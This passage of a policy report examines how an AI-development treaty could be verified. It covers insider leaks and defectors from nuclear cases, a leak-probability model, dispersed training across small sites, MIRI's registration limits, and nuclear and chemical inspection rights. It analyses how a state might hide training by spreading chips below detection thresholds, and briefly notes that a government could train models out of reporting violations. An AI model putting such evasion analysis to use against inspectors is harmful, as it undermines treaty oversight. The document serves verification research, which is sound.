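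Workers at an AI site might also not realise that they were helping to break a treaty. Anyone who worked on the bomb design at Al Atheer knew that Iraq had promised not to build a bomb. A technician installing AI servers would do the same job at a legal site as at an illegal one, because the difference would be whether the government had declared the site. Any worker could check this if the treaty body published its list of declared sites, but states that feared an attack might refuse to allow publication.

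### Three cases of disclosure

Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at its Dimona nuclear centre until 1985, was one of about 150 employees allowed into an underground plant that separated plutonium. American experts who visited Dimona in the 1960s had not found the plant. Vanunu took some 60 photographs there and gave them to the Sunday Times in London in 1986. He said he opposed nuclear weapons and thought the public should know about them. He had also lost his job, and security officers had earlier questioned him about his left-wing politics.

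Nuclear scientists who checked Vanunu's story for the Sunday Times concluded that Israel could have built 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had assumed. A rival newspaper, the Sunday Mirror, had presented him as a conman. Without his photographs, readers would have had little basis for deciding which newspaper to believe. Israeli agents lured Vanunu to Rome and abducted him just before the Sunday Times published his account. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

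Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi bomb designer, left Iraq in 1994. By his own account, the CIA showed little interest at first but later helped get his wife and sons out. He had first-hand knowledge of the organisation, people and purchases of the 1980s programme, and much of what he described matched what inspectors had found. His later claims proved unreliable. In July 2002 he told a US Senate committee that Iraq could have enough weapons-grade uranium for three bombs by 2005, although he had been away for eight years and the programme had ended in 1991. Hussein Kamel, his former superior, had called him "a professional liar", and other Iraqi scientists said he had exaggerated his own role.

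Hamza had reasons to exaggerate, since he wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein and had a memoir to sell. Kamel had reasons to belittle a rival source. Investigators should give most weight to what a defector personally saw, and note when he last saw it. AI hardware and methods change so fast that an engineer's knowledge of a secret cluster could be out of date within a year.

The Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project never went public. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that most of them acted out of ideology. Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, offered information to Soviet intelligence before he moved to the American project. He later accepted money, saying he did so to prove his loyalty. Ted Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. He thought the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that nobody could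 blackmail it at a peace conference.

Between them, the spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which reassured Soviet officials that the design was not American disinformation. The project needed every good physicist it could get, so its security officers could not be too selective. They still tried hard, and one counterintelligence agent worked as a hotel clerk for over two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. Fuchs was not caught until after the war, when British and American codebreakers deciphered Soviet messages.

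The American public, and even Vice-President Harry Truman, knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb, while the Soviet government had copies of the plans. Similarly, a cheating state's newspapers might never mention its secret cluster, but one well-placed spy would be enough to alert the other treaty parties. They might then keep quiet to protect the source, as Western governments seem to have done about Fordow.

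### Programmes that stayed secret for years

South Africa decided in the 1970s to build nuclear weapons. It made six and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in March 1993. Foreign governments had suspected a weapons programme since 1977, when satellites photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, but no insider had publicly confirmed it.

The Soviet biological weapons programme is a more worrying precedent, because it broke a treaty. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons and then expanded its work on them, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme. Western governments suspected a violation, especially after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they learned the programme's scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director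 of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The convention had no inspectors. Soviet citizens also needed permission to travel abroad, so few people who knew the secret had a chance to defect.

### A simple model of leaks

If each person involved has the same small chance *p* of exposing the project in any year, and everyone acts independently, the chance of at least one leak is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(NT)

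where *N* is the number of people and *T* the number of years. The expression (1 − p) is the chance that one person stays silent for one year. Multiplying it by itself *NT* times gives the chance that everyone stays silent throughout.

If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a programme with 7,000 people, about the size of Iraq's, would have a 97% chance of leaking within five years. A team of 500 would have a chance of about 10% over two years. The model therefore implies that small, quick projects are less likely to leak, and a secret training run might be one. But the results depend heavily on *p*, which nobody has measured.

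The best-known attempt to estimate the risk that insiders will expose a secret is Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. Grimes wanted to test conspiracy claims, such as the claim that NASA faked the Moon landings. He took three secrets that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did.

| Secret | Maximum number involved | Years before exposure | Estimated *p* per year |
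|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left Black men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Misleading forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 in 10,000 |

The highest estimate is 60 times the lowest. The chance of a leak in the simple model falls to 13% for the programme of 7,000 people and 0.4% for the team of 500 under the lowest estimate, and rises to more than 99.9% and 22%, respectively, under the highest.

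Grimes's own formula calculates the chance of a leak in one year and then treats it as a steady rate, so it gives 92% instead of 97% for the larger programme when *p* is 1 in 10,000. Three days after he published, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that the equations did not work when the number of people changed over time. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the error, which did not affect his results for groups of constant size.

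### What is wrong with the model

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes more serious objections. Grimes included only secrets that came out, because nobody can count the ones that didn't, and this probably makes *p* too high. He also used the headcounts of whole institutions, which makes *p* too low. His figure of 30,000 for PRISM, for example, is the NSA's entire staff. If only 300 of them knew about the programme, the same calculation gives a *p* about 100 times higher. No one knows which of the two errors is larger.

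Grimes chose large headcounts to be generous to the conspirators. That is reasonable when estimating *p*, but he also counted whole institutions for the conspiracies he was testing, including all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak. Hagen thinks a few hundred might have been enough to fake a Moon landing. His criticism of the headcounts is sound, although his wider aim is to stop people from dismissing conspiracy theories out of hand, and he gives some doubtful ones more credit than they deserve.

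Dimona shows how much the headcount matters. The hidden plant had been running for about 20 years when Vanunu spoke out. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, the model gives a 99.5% chance of a leak in that time if all 2,700 employees could have revealed the secret, but 26% if only the 150 with access could have.

The model also treats *p* as the same everywhere, but it depends on fear and opportunity. If the Soviet biological programme had 30,000 people for 15 years, the model would predict about 45 leaks at a *p* of 1 in 10,000 per person per year. Those people's chances of leaking were also not independent, because they all lived under the same secret police and closed borders. When such a regime weakens or falls, many of them become free to talk at once. Inspectors reached the fuel for Syria's reactor only after Assad lost power.

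Many leaks also fail to expose anything. Security officers on the Manhattan Project investigated over 1,500 cases of leaked classified information, most of them apparently accidental, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*. If the project averaged 100,000 workers over three years, that is one case a year for every 200 workers, or 50 times the rate assumed above. In one case, several Protestant ministers in the American South preached about the devastating energy in uranium-235. Investigators traced their sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

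Even accurate leaks may have no effect. Hagen points out that Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, described the NSA's access to internet traffic in 2006, and that two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also gave warnings. Little changed until Edward Snowden released documents in 2013. A treaty body could probably use a weak leak better than the press did, provided its inspectors had a site to check it against, as they did when the engineer described Iraq's calutron project in 1991.

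The philosopher M Dentith has noted that none of the three whistleblowers in Grimes's sample had taken part in the wrongdoing. They came across it through their work. This is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty, because accountants, network engineers and staff on neighbouring projects might also notice a secret cluster, and a government can't easily vet everyone who might.

### Automation and the number of researchers

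AI projects could soon need far fewer people than these headcounts suggest. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If the trend continues, a state could run a secret project with a small group of loyal researchers and many copies of a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that automation could weaken any check that relies on people revealing what they know.

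The effect on the whole workforce would be smaller. Suppose a secret cluster needs 1,700 builders for one year, then 150 operators and 500 researchers for two years. That makes 3,000 person-years, and with *p* at 1 in 10,000, the chance of a leak is 26%. Cutting the researchers from 500 to 100 lowers that chance to 20%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the builders, whom language models do not replace.

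This calculation probably understates how much automation would help secrecy, because the researchers are the people most likely to know the project's purpose. A builder's tip might lead only to a large building with a good cover story. Automation would also remove many of the employees whom foreign intelligence services would most like to recruit. Models might report violations if developers trained them to. A government running a secret project could train that behaviour out, but it would need staff to do this, and they could reveal the project.

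Foreign governments may also notice when leading researchers disappear from public life. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. AI researchers are more visible, since they publish papers, speak at conferences and change employers in public. Some specialities are also very small. One academic interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A state that wanted to disable monitoring devices on its chips would probably need such researchers.

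A halt in publishing is a weaker clue now than it was in 1942, though. AI companies keep much of their best work to themselves, so a researcher who stops publishing may simply have taken a better-paid job at one of them. The pool of good AI researchers is also much larger than the pool of wartime nuclear physicists, so a state could leave its most famous scientists where they were and staff the project with lesser-known ones.

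Nationality also affects the risk. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says that by some measures nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, and that a secret American project probably could not complete background checks on many of the people it would want. The Manhattan Project had the same difficulty and hired Klaus Fuchs, who was a Soviet spy. A Chinese project could draw more heavily on its own citizens, whose families mostly live in China.

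*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but bury it in disinformation, so human sources will become more important. It also warns that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their agents, which would make those sources harder to protect.

### Rewards, asylum and interviews

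Ordinary whistleblower laws would do little to expose a government's own secret project. They protect employees from their employers, but a worker who exposed a secret state cluster would more likely be charged with espionage than fired. Even protection from employers is new in AI. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, found that AI workers in the United States had no dedicated protection. California has since introduced some through SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

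*Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes a scheme that states would accept as part of the treaty. Employees in relevant jobs would regularly visit an office secured by the inspectors. Every visit would last the same time, so nobody could tell who had reported something. Employees could also check their employer's declarations on a computer there, without the employer seeing the screen or the inspectors seeing trade secrets. An engineer who knew of no violation might still notice that a declaration was wrong.

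According to the proposal itself, such visits would be impractical for every employee of the largest suppliers, since the chip manufacturer TSMC and Amazon's cloud business each have about 100,000 employees. A cheating government would also leave the staff of its secret site off the list. Inspectors could compare the list with published papers and social media, and ask to meet anyone who was missing. A government could make excuses to keep a few people away, but it could hardly do so for several hundred.

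Money might persuade some people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues describe a case in which three people shared $83 million after reporting the misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch. A treaty body could not expect to collect fines from a state it had accused, so its members would have to pay the rewards themselves, though the sums would be small compared with the cost of the chips.

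Rewards and asylum also attract liars. Curveball was seeking asylum in Germany when he invented his story. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests paying only when inspectors can confirm a claim independently. That would discourage false claims, but it would deny payment to honest witnesses whose evidence the government had destroyed. Asylum is harder to make conditional because witnesses need safety before inspectors finish checking their claims.

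For many potential defectors, the greatest obstacle would be the danger to their families. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and reappeared in the United States. American officials told the Washington Post that he had provided useful information and that the CIA had set aside $5 million for him. They said he had then become worried about his family in Iran. He went home in July 2010, saying that the CIA had kidnapped him, and Iran hanged him in 2016. Any reward or offer of asylum would have to cover relatives, and somebody would have to get them out of the country before the government discovered the defection.

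The Security Council tried to address this problem in Iraq. Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, let inspectors interview Iraqis abroad and take their families with them. No such interviews took place before the invasion. Hans Blix, who led the non-nuclear inspections, told the council on 7 March 2003 that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews inside Iraq and only 10 had accepted on its terms. Some American officials took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. The Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles, so most of those who refused were probably afraid of their own government or of being misquoted.

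## One large site or many small ones

A state could also divide its secret cluster among several buildings. Each would draw less power and attract less attention, but inspectors would have more chances to find one, and usually more people could reveal one. Before 2023, developers could not efficiently train a large model on chips that were far apart. Newer methods have made this practical, though training is still slower or produces a worse model.

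### Why developers train in one place

Developers usually give each group of chips a copy of the model and a different share of the data. Each group calculates how the weights should change, and the groups then average their results so that all the copies stay identical. The groups repeat this at every training step, often hundreds of thousands of times, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished.

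Each exchange includes a number for every weight in the model, so the chips need extremely fast connections. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, give typical speeds of hundreds of gigabytes a second inside a server and tens of gigabytes a second between servers in the same datacenter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what would happen over home internet connections that upload 60 million bits a second. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, one exchange would take

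2 × (671 × 10⁹ weights) × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 8 days

where the factor of two covers sending and receiving. The model needed about 235,000 exchanges, so training it this way would take some 5,000 years.

The largest developers can train one model across several sites by connecting them with very fast private networks. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, according to *multicluster training*, a researcher's notes on the subject. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that work on a single job. A state could connect a few secret sites in the same way, but investigators might notice it buying and installing the network equipment.

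### Training with fewer exchanges

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo that needs far fewer exchanges. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites average their changes, which cuts the traffic by a factor of up to 500. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the combined model learns a little less from the same amount of computation.

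The loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the computation, so the developer needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, *n* sites need

1.5^(log₈ *n*)

times as much computation as one. That is about 1.6 times for ten sites and 6 times for 10,000. The second figure is a long extrapolation from experiments with a few sites.

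Compression reduces the traffic further. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers in its update, using 2 bits for each number's value and 12 for its position. This took 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each, a reduction of about 146 times. Each site kept a record of what it left out and added it to later updates.

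Splitting training across a few well-equipped sites can cause very little loss of quality. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four American regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second (Gbps). Models trained with this method averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. In simulations with eight datacenters, the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for conventional training.

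### The largest dispersed runs

The largest training run completed over ordinary internet connections appears to be the one that produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run used about 5 × 10²³ operations. Communication took little time, about 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of computing.

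The finished model was about as good as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in conventional datacenters in 2023 on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with Llama's 65.6%, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with Llama's 84.3%. But Llama 2 was three years old by then, and the reference cluster could do about 1,500 times as much computation in 100 days as the whole Covenant run used.

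Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports a much shorter trial of a larger model, which had 100 billion weights and was trained on 48 chips in five American datacenters. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. The developers stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the run only tested the system.

Dispersed training can also work on less powerful hardware. Avraham and colleagues trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Machines left the run 607 times without stopping it, and the system was 63% as efficient as a conventional H100 cluster. However, dispersed training can produce a worse model. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained across three supercomputers that reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for conventional training. Perplexity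 measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better, and this gap is large.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about a thousandth as much computation as the leading models. The computation used in these runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the leading models, but Epoch doubted that they would catch up this decade, mainly because volunteer projects would struggle to gather enough chips. A state that already had 100,000 chips would not have that problem, so the small size of past runs is weak evidence that a state could not train a large model across many small sites.

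### Three layouts for the same cluster

The table compares three ways to arrange the reference cluster. The third splits it into sites of 16 H100s, the largest that could go unregistered under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

| | One site | Ten sites | 6,250 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips per site | 100,000 | 10,000 | 16 |
| Power per site | 150 MW | 15 MW | 24 kW |
| Operating staff, all sites | 150 | 250 | 100 or more travelling technicians |
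| Traffic between sites | None | About 2 Gbps per site | Up to about 1 Gbps per site, most of the time |
| Servers delivered to each site | 12,500 | 1,250 | 2 |
| Unexpected interruptions | 47 a day | 5 a day per site | One per site every four months |
| Computation needed for the same result | 1 | Up to 1.6 times | About 5.5 times |

The staff figures are rough assumptions. Each of the ten sites has three posts staffed around the clock, which takes five people per post, plus ten day workers. The smallest sites have no permanent staff, but a technician visits each one once a month, and each technician makes three visits a day. The interruption figures are scaled up from Meta's experience with Llama 3. The traffic figure for ten sites assumes a model with a trillion weights, Covenant's compression and an exchange every 20 minutes.

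A 15 MW site would still need its own transformers and a row of cooling units. It would be slightly above the 10 MW at which Joshua Clymer's image classifier began to miss datacenters, and more efficient chips could bring it below 10 MW within a few years. Its data traffic would be unremarkable for a business of that size. But if an intelligence service could monitor the connections, it might notice the same ten addresses exchanging data every 20 minutes.

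A site with 16 chips would use about as much power as 20 American homes and could be cooled by ordinary air conditioners, so satellites would be almost useless for finding it. Running thousands of these sites would be difficult, however. Each would need a room, an electricity account and a fast internet connection, so landlords, neighbours and network companies might notice something odd. If a quarter of the interruptions needed a visit, technicians would make about 12 emergency trips a day on top of their regular rounds, whereas technicians at a single large site would already be in the building.

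Small sites are also short of memory. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, so the 1,280 GB in a site's 16 H100s is enough for a model with 80 billion weights. A model with a trillion weights would have to be split across at least 13 sites, which would have to exchange data almost constantly. Avraham and colleagues and Cruz also split their models across sites. Splitting the model would leave fewer complete copies that could diverge, so the 5.5-fold penalty in the table may be too high.

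Dispersal also gives inspectors more time. A run that takes 100 days at one site could take nearly 160 days at ten, or about 550 days at 6,250 if the formula holds. The state could add chips to finish sooner, but it would then have more purchases to hide.

### When dispersal makes discovery less likely

Suppose inspectors would find a single large site with probability *Q*, and each of *n* small sites with probability *q*. If the discoveries are independent, their chance of finding at least one small site is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Dispersal makes any discovery less likely only if

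*q* < 1 − (1 − *Q*)^(1/*n*)

For a large site with a 50% chance of discovery, each of ten smaller sites would need a chance below about 6.7%.

| Chance of finding one large site | Break-even chance per site, ten sites | Break-even chance per site, 6,250 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 1 in 28,000 |
| 50% | 6.7% | 1 in 9,000 |
| 90% | 21% | 1 in 2,700 |

Ten sites could meet this condition if inspectors can make only a limited number of visits. In the earlier example for China, analysts were left with 35 innocent industrial sites and one secret 150 MW cluster. Visiting 35 of those 36 sites would give inspectors a 97% chance of finding the cluster. Suppose the cluster were split into ten 15 MW sites. If industrial sites of around that size use as much electricity in total as those of around 150 MW, the list would contain 350 innocent sites and ten secret ones. Inspectors making 35 visits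 would then have about a 65% chance of finding at least one secret site.

The rule is often wrong to treat every discovery as equally bad for the state. Losing one of ten sites might remove only a tenth of the state's computing power. At the break-even point for *Q* = 50%, a state with ten unconnected sites would expect to lose 6.7% of its computing power, compared with 50% for a state with one site. But if the first discovery always led inspectors to the other nine, the expected loss would be 50% again. A state that mainly feared exposure would gain little from keeping the other nine, because one proven violation could end the treaty or bring sanctions.

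Finding one site is also likely to help expose others in the same project, because they may share a supplier, a design or a maintenance crew, and they have to exchange data. Once American analysts took an interest in Tarmiya, the United States had reason to bomb its twin at Ash Sharqat too. Using separate builders and suppliers would weaken these links but bring more people into the project.

Inspectors could also find a small site without recognising it as part of a larger project. A room with 16 chips could belong to a university or a small company, and its owner could deny any connection with such a project. Inspectors might need to trace the room's network traffic or find several similar rooms before they had good evidence of a violation.

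### Chips and people are harder to disperse

Dispersal weakens satellite searches much more than it weakens chip tracking or whistleblowing. A smaller building has a smaller power supply and gives off less heat, but the same 100,000 chips would be missing from a register wherever the state put them. If the state bought more chips to make up for the inefficiency of dispersed training, more would be missing.

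The simple leak model gives a similar result for people, because it counts everyone involved wherever they work. Dividing the same staff among ten sites reduces each site's risk exactly to the break-even value, so the overall risk does not change. In practice, splitting the project would probably require more staff and time, which would raise the overall risk. Telling each worker about only one site would help the state somewhat, because a defector could then reveal less.

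*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists "large, decentralized collections of AI chips" alongside hidden datacenters as things inspectors must rule out. Its approach suits this threat because its main methods for detecting undeclared computing include whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images as a less robust supplement. However, it warns that whistleblowing depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

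Dispersed training is also one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for secret datacenters. They expect large training runs to stay in a few big datacenters while such runs are legal, but think a state breaking a ban might spread them out. Inspectors may therefore need to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

Declared sites could also take part in a dispersed run. To prevent this, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but an outside connection only fast enough to answer users' questions in text. The idea still seems sound, but compression like Covenant's means the limit would have to be much tighter than the one needed to stop older training methods.

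### MIRI's limits on small clusters

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Its registration limit of 16 H100s applies to each cluster. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have connections totalling more than 25 Gbps between machines, or work together over a network.

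The last condition already made secret dispersed training illegal, but inspectors would have struggled to enforce it because a state could keep thousands of small groups of chips below the registration limit and deny any link between them. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* proposed closing this gap by also requiring registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

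The added memory limit matters for chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed. Nvidia's H20 has only about 15% of an H100's computing power but slightly more memory. Under the original rule, an unregistered site could have had more than 100 H20s. The memory limit reduces that to 13, too few to hold a very large model.

MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a model as large as today's leading ones and require five times as many sites. These are rough estimates, because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to scales nobody has tried. Such a project would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit every one. MIRI thinks that this, combined with chip tracking, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections on demand, would make the operation highly unlikely to stay secret.

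That conclusion seems reasonable for the largest models, but not for every run that the treaty would ban. A site with 16 H100s could perform about 10²³ operations in 100 days at 40% of its rated speed. Ten such sites could together exceed the limit of 10²⁴, or about 20 if they used slower 16-bit arithmetic. Inspectors would be unlikely to find so few small rooms unless someone told them or they noticed that chips were missing. Such a run would be thousands of times smaller than the leading runs could be, but better training methods would let a run of that size produce a more capable model each year.

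The two public internet runs also show that whether a participant must register depends heavily on hardware. Each Covenant participant had at least eight B200s, which exceed both the computing and the memory limits, so all would have had to register. Most of the 330 machines that Avraham and colleagues used were far below the limits, yet their run used about 2.6 × 10²² operations, enough to need approval under the draft treaty.

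### States and private groups

A private group breaking a treaty would have to hide from its own government as well as foreign inspectors. It could not easily get a 150 MW grid connection without officials knowing, and it could not keep the police out. It might also be unable to afford a large site, and could use dispersed training to pool chips from many owners.

A state has less to gain from spreading its computing power across many small sites. It can build a large site on land it controls, connect it to the grid without disclosing the connection, and guard it. Epoch AI expects the leading companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient datacenters, and the same would be true of a state that could keep a large site secret. It would lose some computing power and have to trust more people if it dispersed.

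However, guards and secrecy laws do not stop foreign satellites from photographing a site. Unlike most private groups, a state also has a reason to disperse its chips to protect them from attack. Iran gave this reason for building Fordow as a backup to Natanz. For these purposes, a few medium-sized sites would probably be better than thousands of tiny ones, because the state could still guard them and connect them with its own fibre. Inspectors who searched only for sites of 100 MW or more would miss these medium-sized sites.

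## What inspectors may visit and what happens when they are refused

Satellite images, chip records and informants can point to a suspicious building, but usually somebody has to go inside to find out what it is. At first, nuclear inspectors had a routine right to visit only sites that a state had declared. Governments widened that right after they learned how much Iraq had hidden, but they found no reliable way to deal with a state that refuses.

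### From declared plants to other buildings

Most safeguards agreements follow a model the IAEA adopted in the early 1970s, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). On routine visits, inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points" in a declared plant, such as the places where operators measure uranium, and look at the plant's records. They give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and usually a week's notice elsewhere, though they can make some visits unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors. These rules suit checking that declared uranium is where it should be.

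The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997 in response to Iraq, goes much further. A state that accepts it must describe every building on each nuclear site and supply a map. The state must also report nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit any place on a declared site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already there for another inspection. Under these rules they could have entered the buildings at Tuwaitha where Iraq tested its calutrons.

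Inspectors have weaker rights away from declared places. The IAEA can name any location in the country, but at first only to take environmental samples, such as surface wipes that pick up uranium particles. Inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples don't settle the question. AI chips leave no such particles, so an AI treaty that copied this rule would be nearly useless against a hidden datacenter. The treaty would need to give inspectors the right to look inside from the start.

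States also choose whether to accept the protocol. It was in force in 141 of them in March 2023, according to an IAEA leaflet. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021.

### North Korea's refusal in 1993

The IAEA can also use an older power and request a special inspection when ordinary visits and the state's explanations leave a serious question open. The agency must first consult the state, and it needs the state's agreement to visit additional places. If the state objects, the IAEA's board can declare the matter urgent and call on the state to comply.

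In January 1992 the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection* reported that the IAEA had carried out only about half a dozen special inspections in 20 years. Hans Blix, then its head, wanted to use them more and set up an office to gather information from intelligence agencies and other sources. A few months later Romania's new government asked for a special inspection itself, to clear up plutonium experiments that the Ceaușescu regime had not reported, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard. The first real test of special inspections was in North Korea.

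Blix described the dispute to the Security Council in a briefing published by the IAEA (1993). North Korea had declared that it separated a small quantity of plutonium once, in 1990. Inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times, and the plutonium did not match the waste. The inspectors concentrated on finding the missing waste because it was much harder to hide than the plutonium. A few kilograms of plutonium are no bigger than a fist, but separating each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste.

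Two sites at the Yongbyon nuclear centre looked like waste stores. Agency officials had visited one, a building, in September 1992, and their hosts told them it had a single storey. Satellite pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey, which landscaping had since hidden. Pictures of the other site showed workers covering a store with earth. They had also removed the road and planted trees.

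Blix first asked for an informal visit, at a meeting that began on 30 November 1992, because he thought North Korea would accept it more easily than a formal one. He made the formal request on 9 February 1993. North Korea replied that the sites were military, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply. By then, more than five months had passed since the first request, longer than the 100-day training run used as an example for the reference cluster.

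North Korea never gave the inspectors what they needed. In May 1994 it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented them from working out the reactor's history, according to the IAEA. It expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2009) argued that the refusal made the agency reluctant to request other special inspections, even where it had good grounds. The Mail & Guardian's *UN nuclear agency mulls more 'special inspections'* (2010) reported that the IAEA's head of inspections called them a "normal tool" that the agency should use more often. The agency still did not request one when Syria kept inspectors away from the sites linked to al-Kibar. Its caution is understandable, because a state that rejects a formal request without penalty shows other states that they can do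 the same.

### Challenge inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, was meant to solve this problem by removing the right to refuse. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state. The treaty organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. In the meantime, the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site.

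On paper, challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are close to what an AI treaty would need. But no member state had requested one by July 2025, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, the body that carries out the convention. Governments have instead asked the OPCW for missions agreed case by case, including in Syria, Ukraine and Britain. The practical arrangements for challenge inspections were also incomplete, as 51 of the 193 member states had not told the OPCW where an inspection team could enter their country.

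The United States has publicly accused Russia and Iran of breaking the convention without demanding a challenge inspection in either country. It may have feared revealing its sources, provoking a demand in return, or finding nothing and appearing to clear the accused state. An inspection that finds nothing can help the accused state. The Washington Institute writes that Iran used visits arranged in advance to obtain "no findings" statements from the IAEA, which it then presented as proof of compliance.

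| Right | Where inspectors may go | Notice | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine safeguards inspection | Agreed points in declared plants | 24 hours to a week, with some unannounced visits | In regular use |
| Additional Protocol access | Anywhere on a declared site; elsewhere, at first only to take samples | 2 or 24 hours | In regular use |
| Special inspection | Other places, with the state's agreement | None fixed; consultation comes first | Rarely used; North Korea refused in 1993 |
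| Challenge inspection | Any place in a member state | 12 hours before arrival, then up to 108 hours before entry | Never requested by July 2025 |

### Combining declarations, visits and outside information

The IAEA rarely relies on a visit alone. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) describes how the agency compares a state's reports with its inspectors' findings and with information from other sources, such as news reports, trade data and foreign governments. An internal database collects published material twice a day and ranks each item by likely relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. In North Korea, the agency had already found discrepancies between the country's declaration and the samples inspectors took, which gave it a reason to take the satellite pictures seriously.

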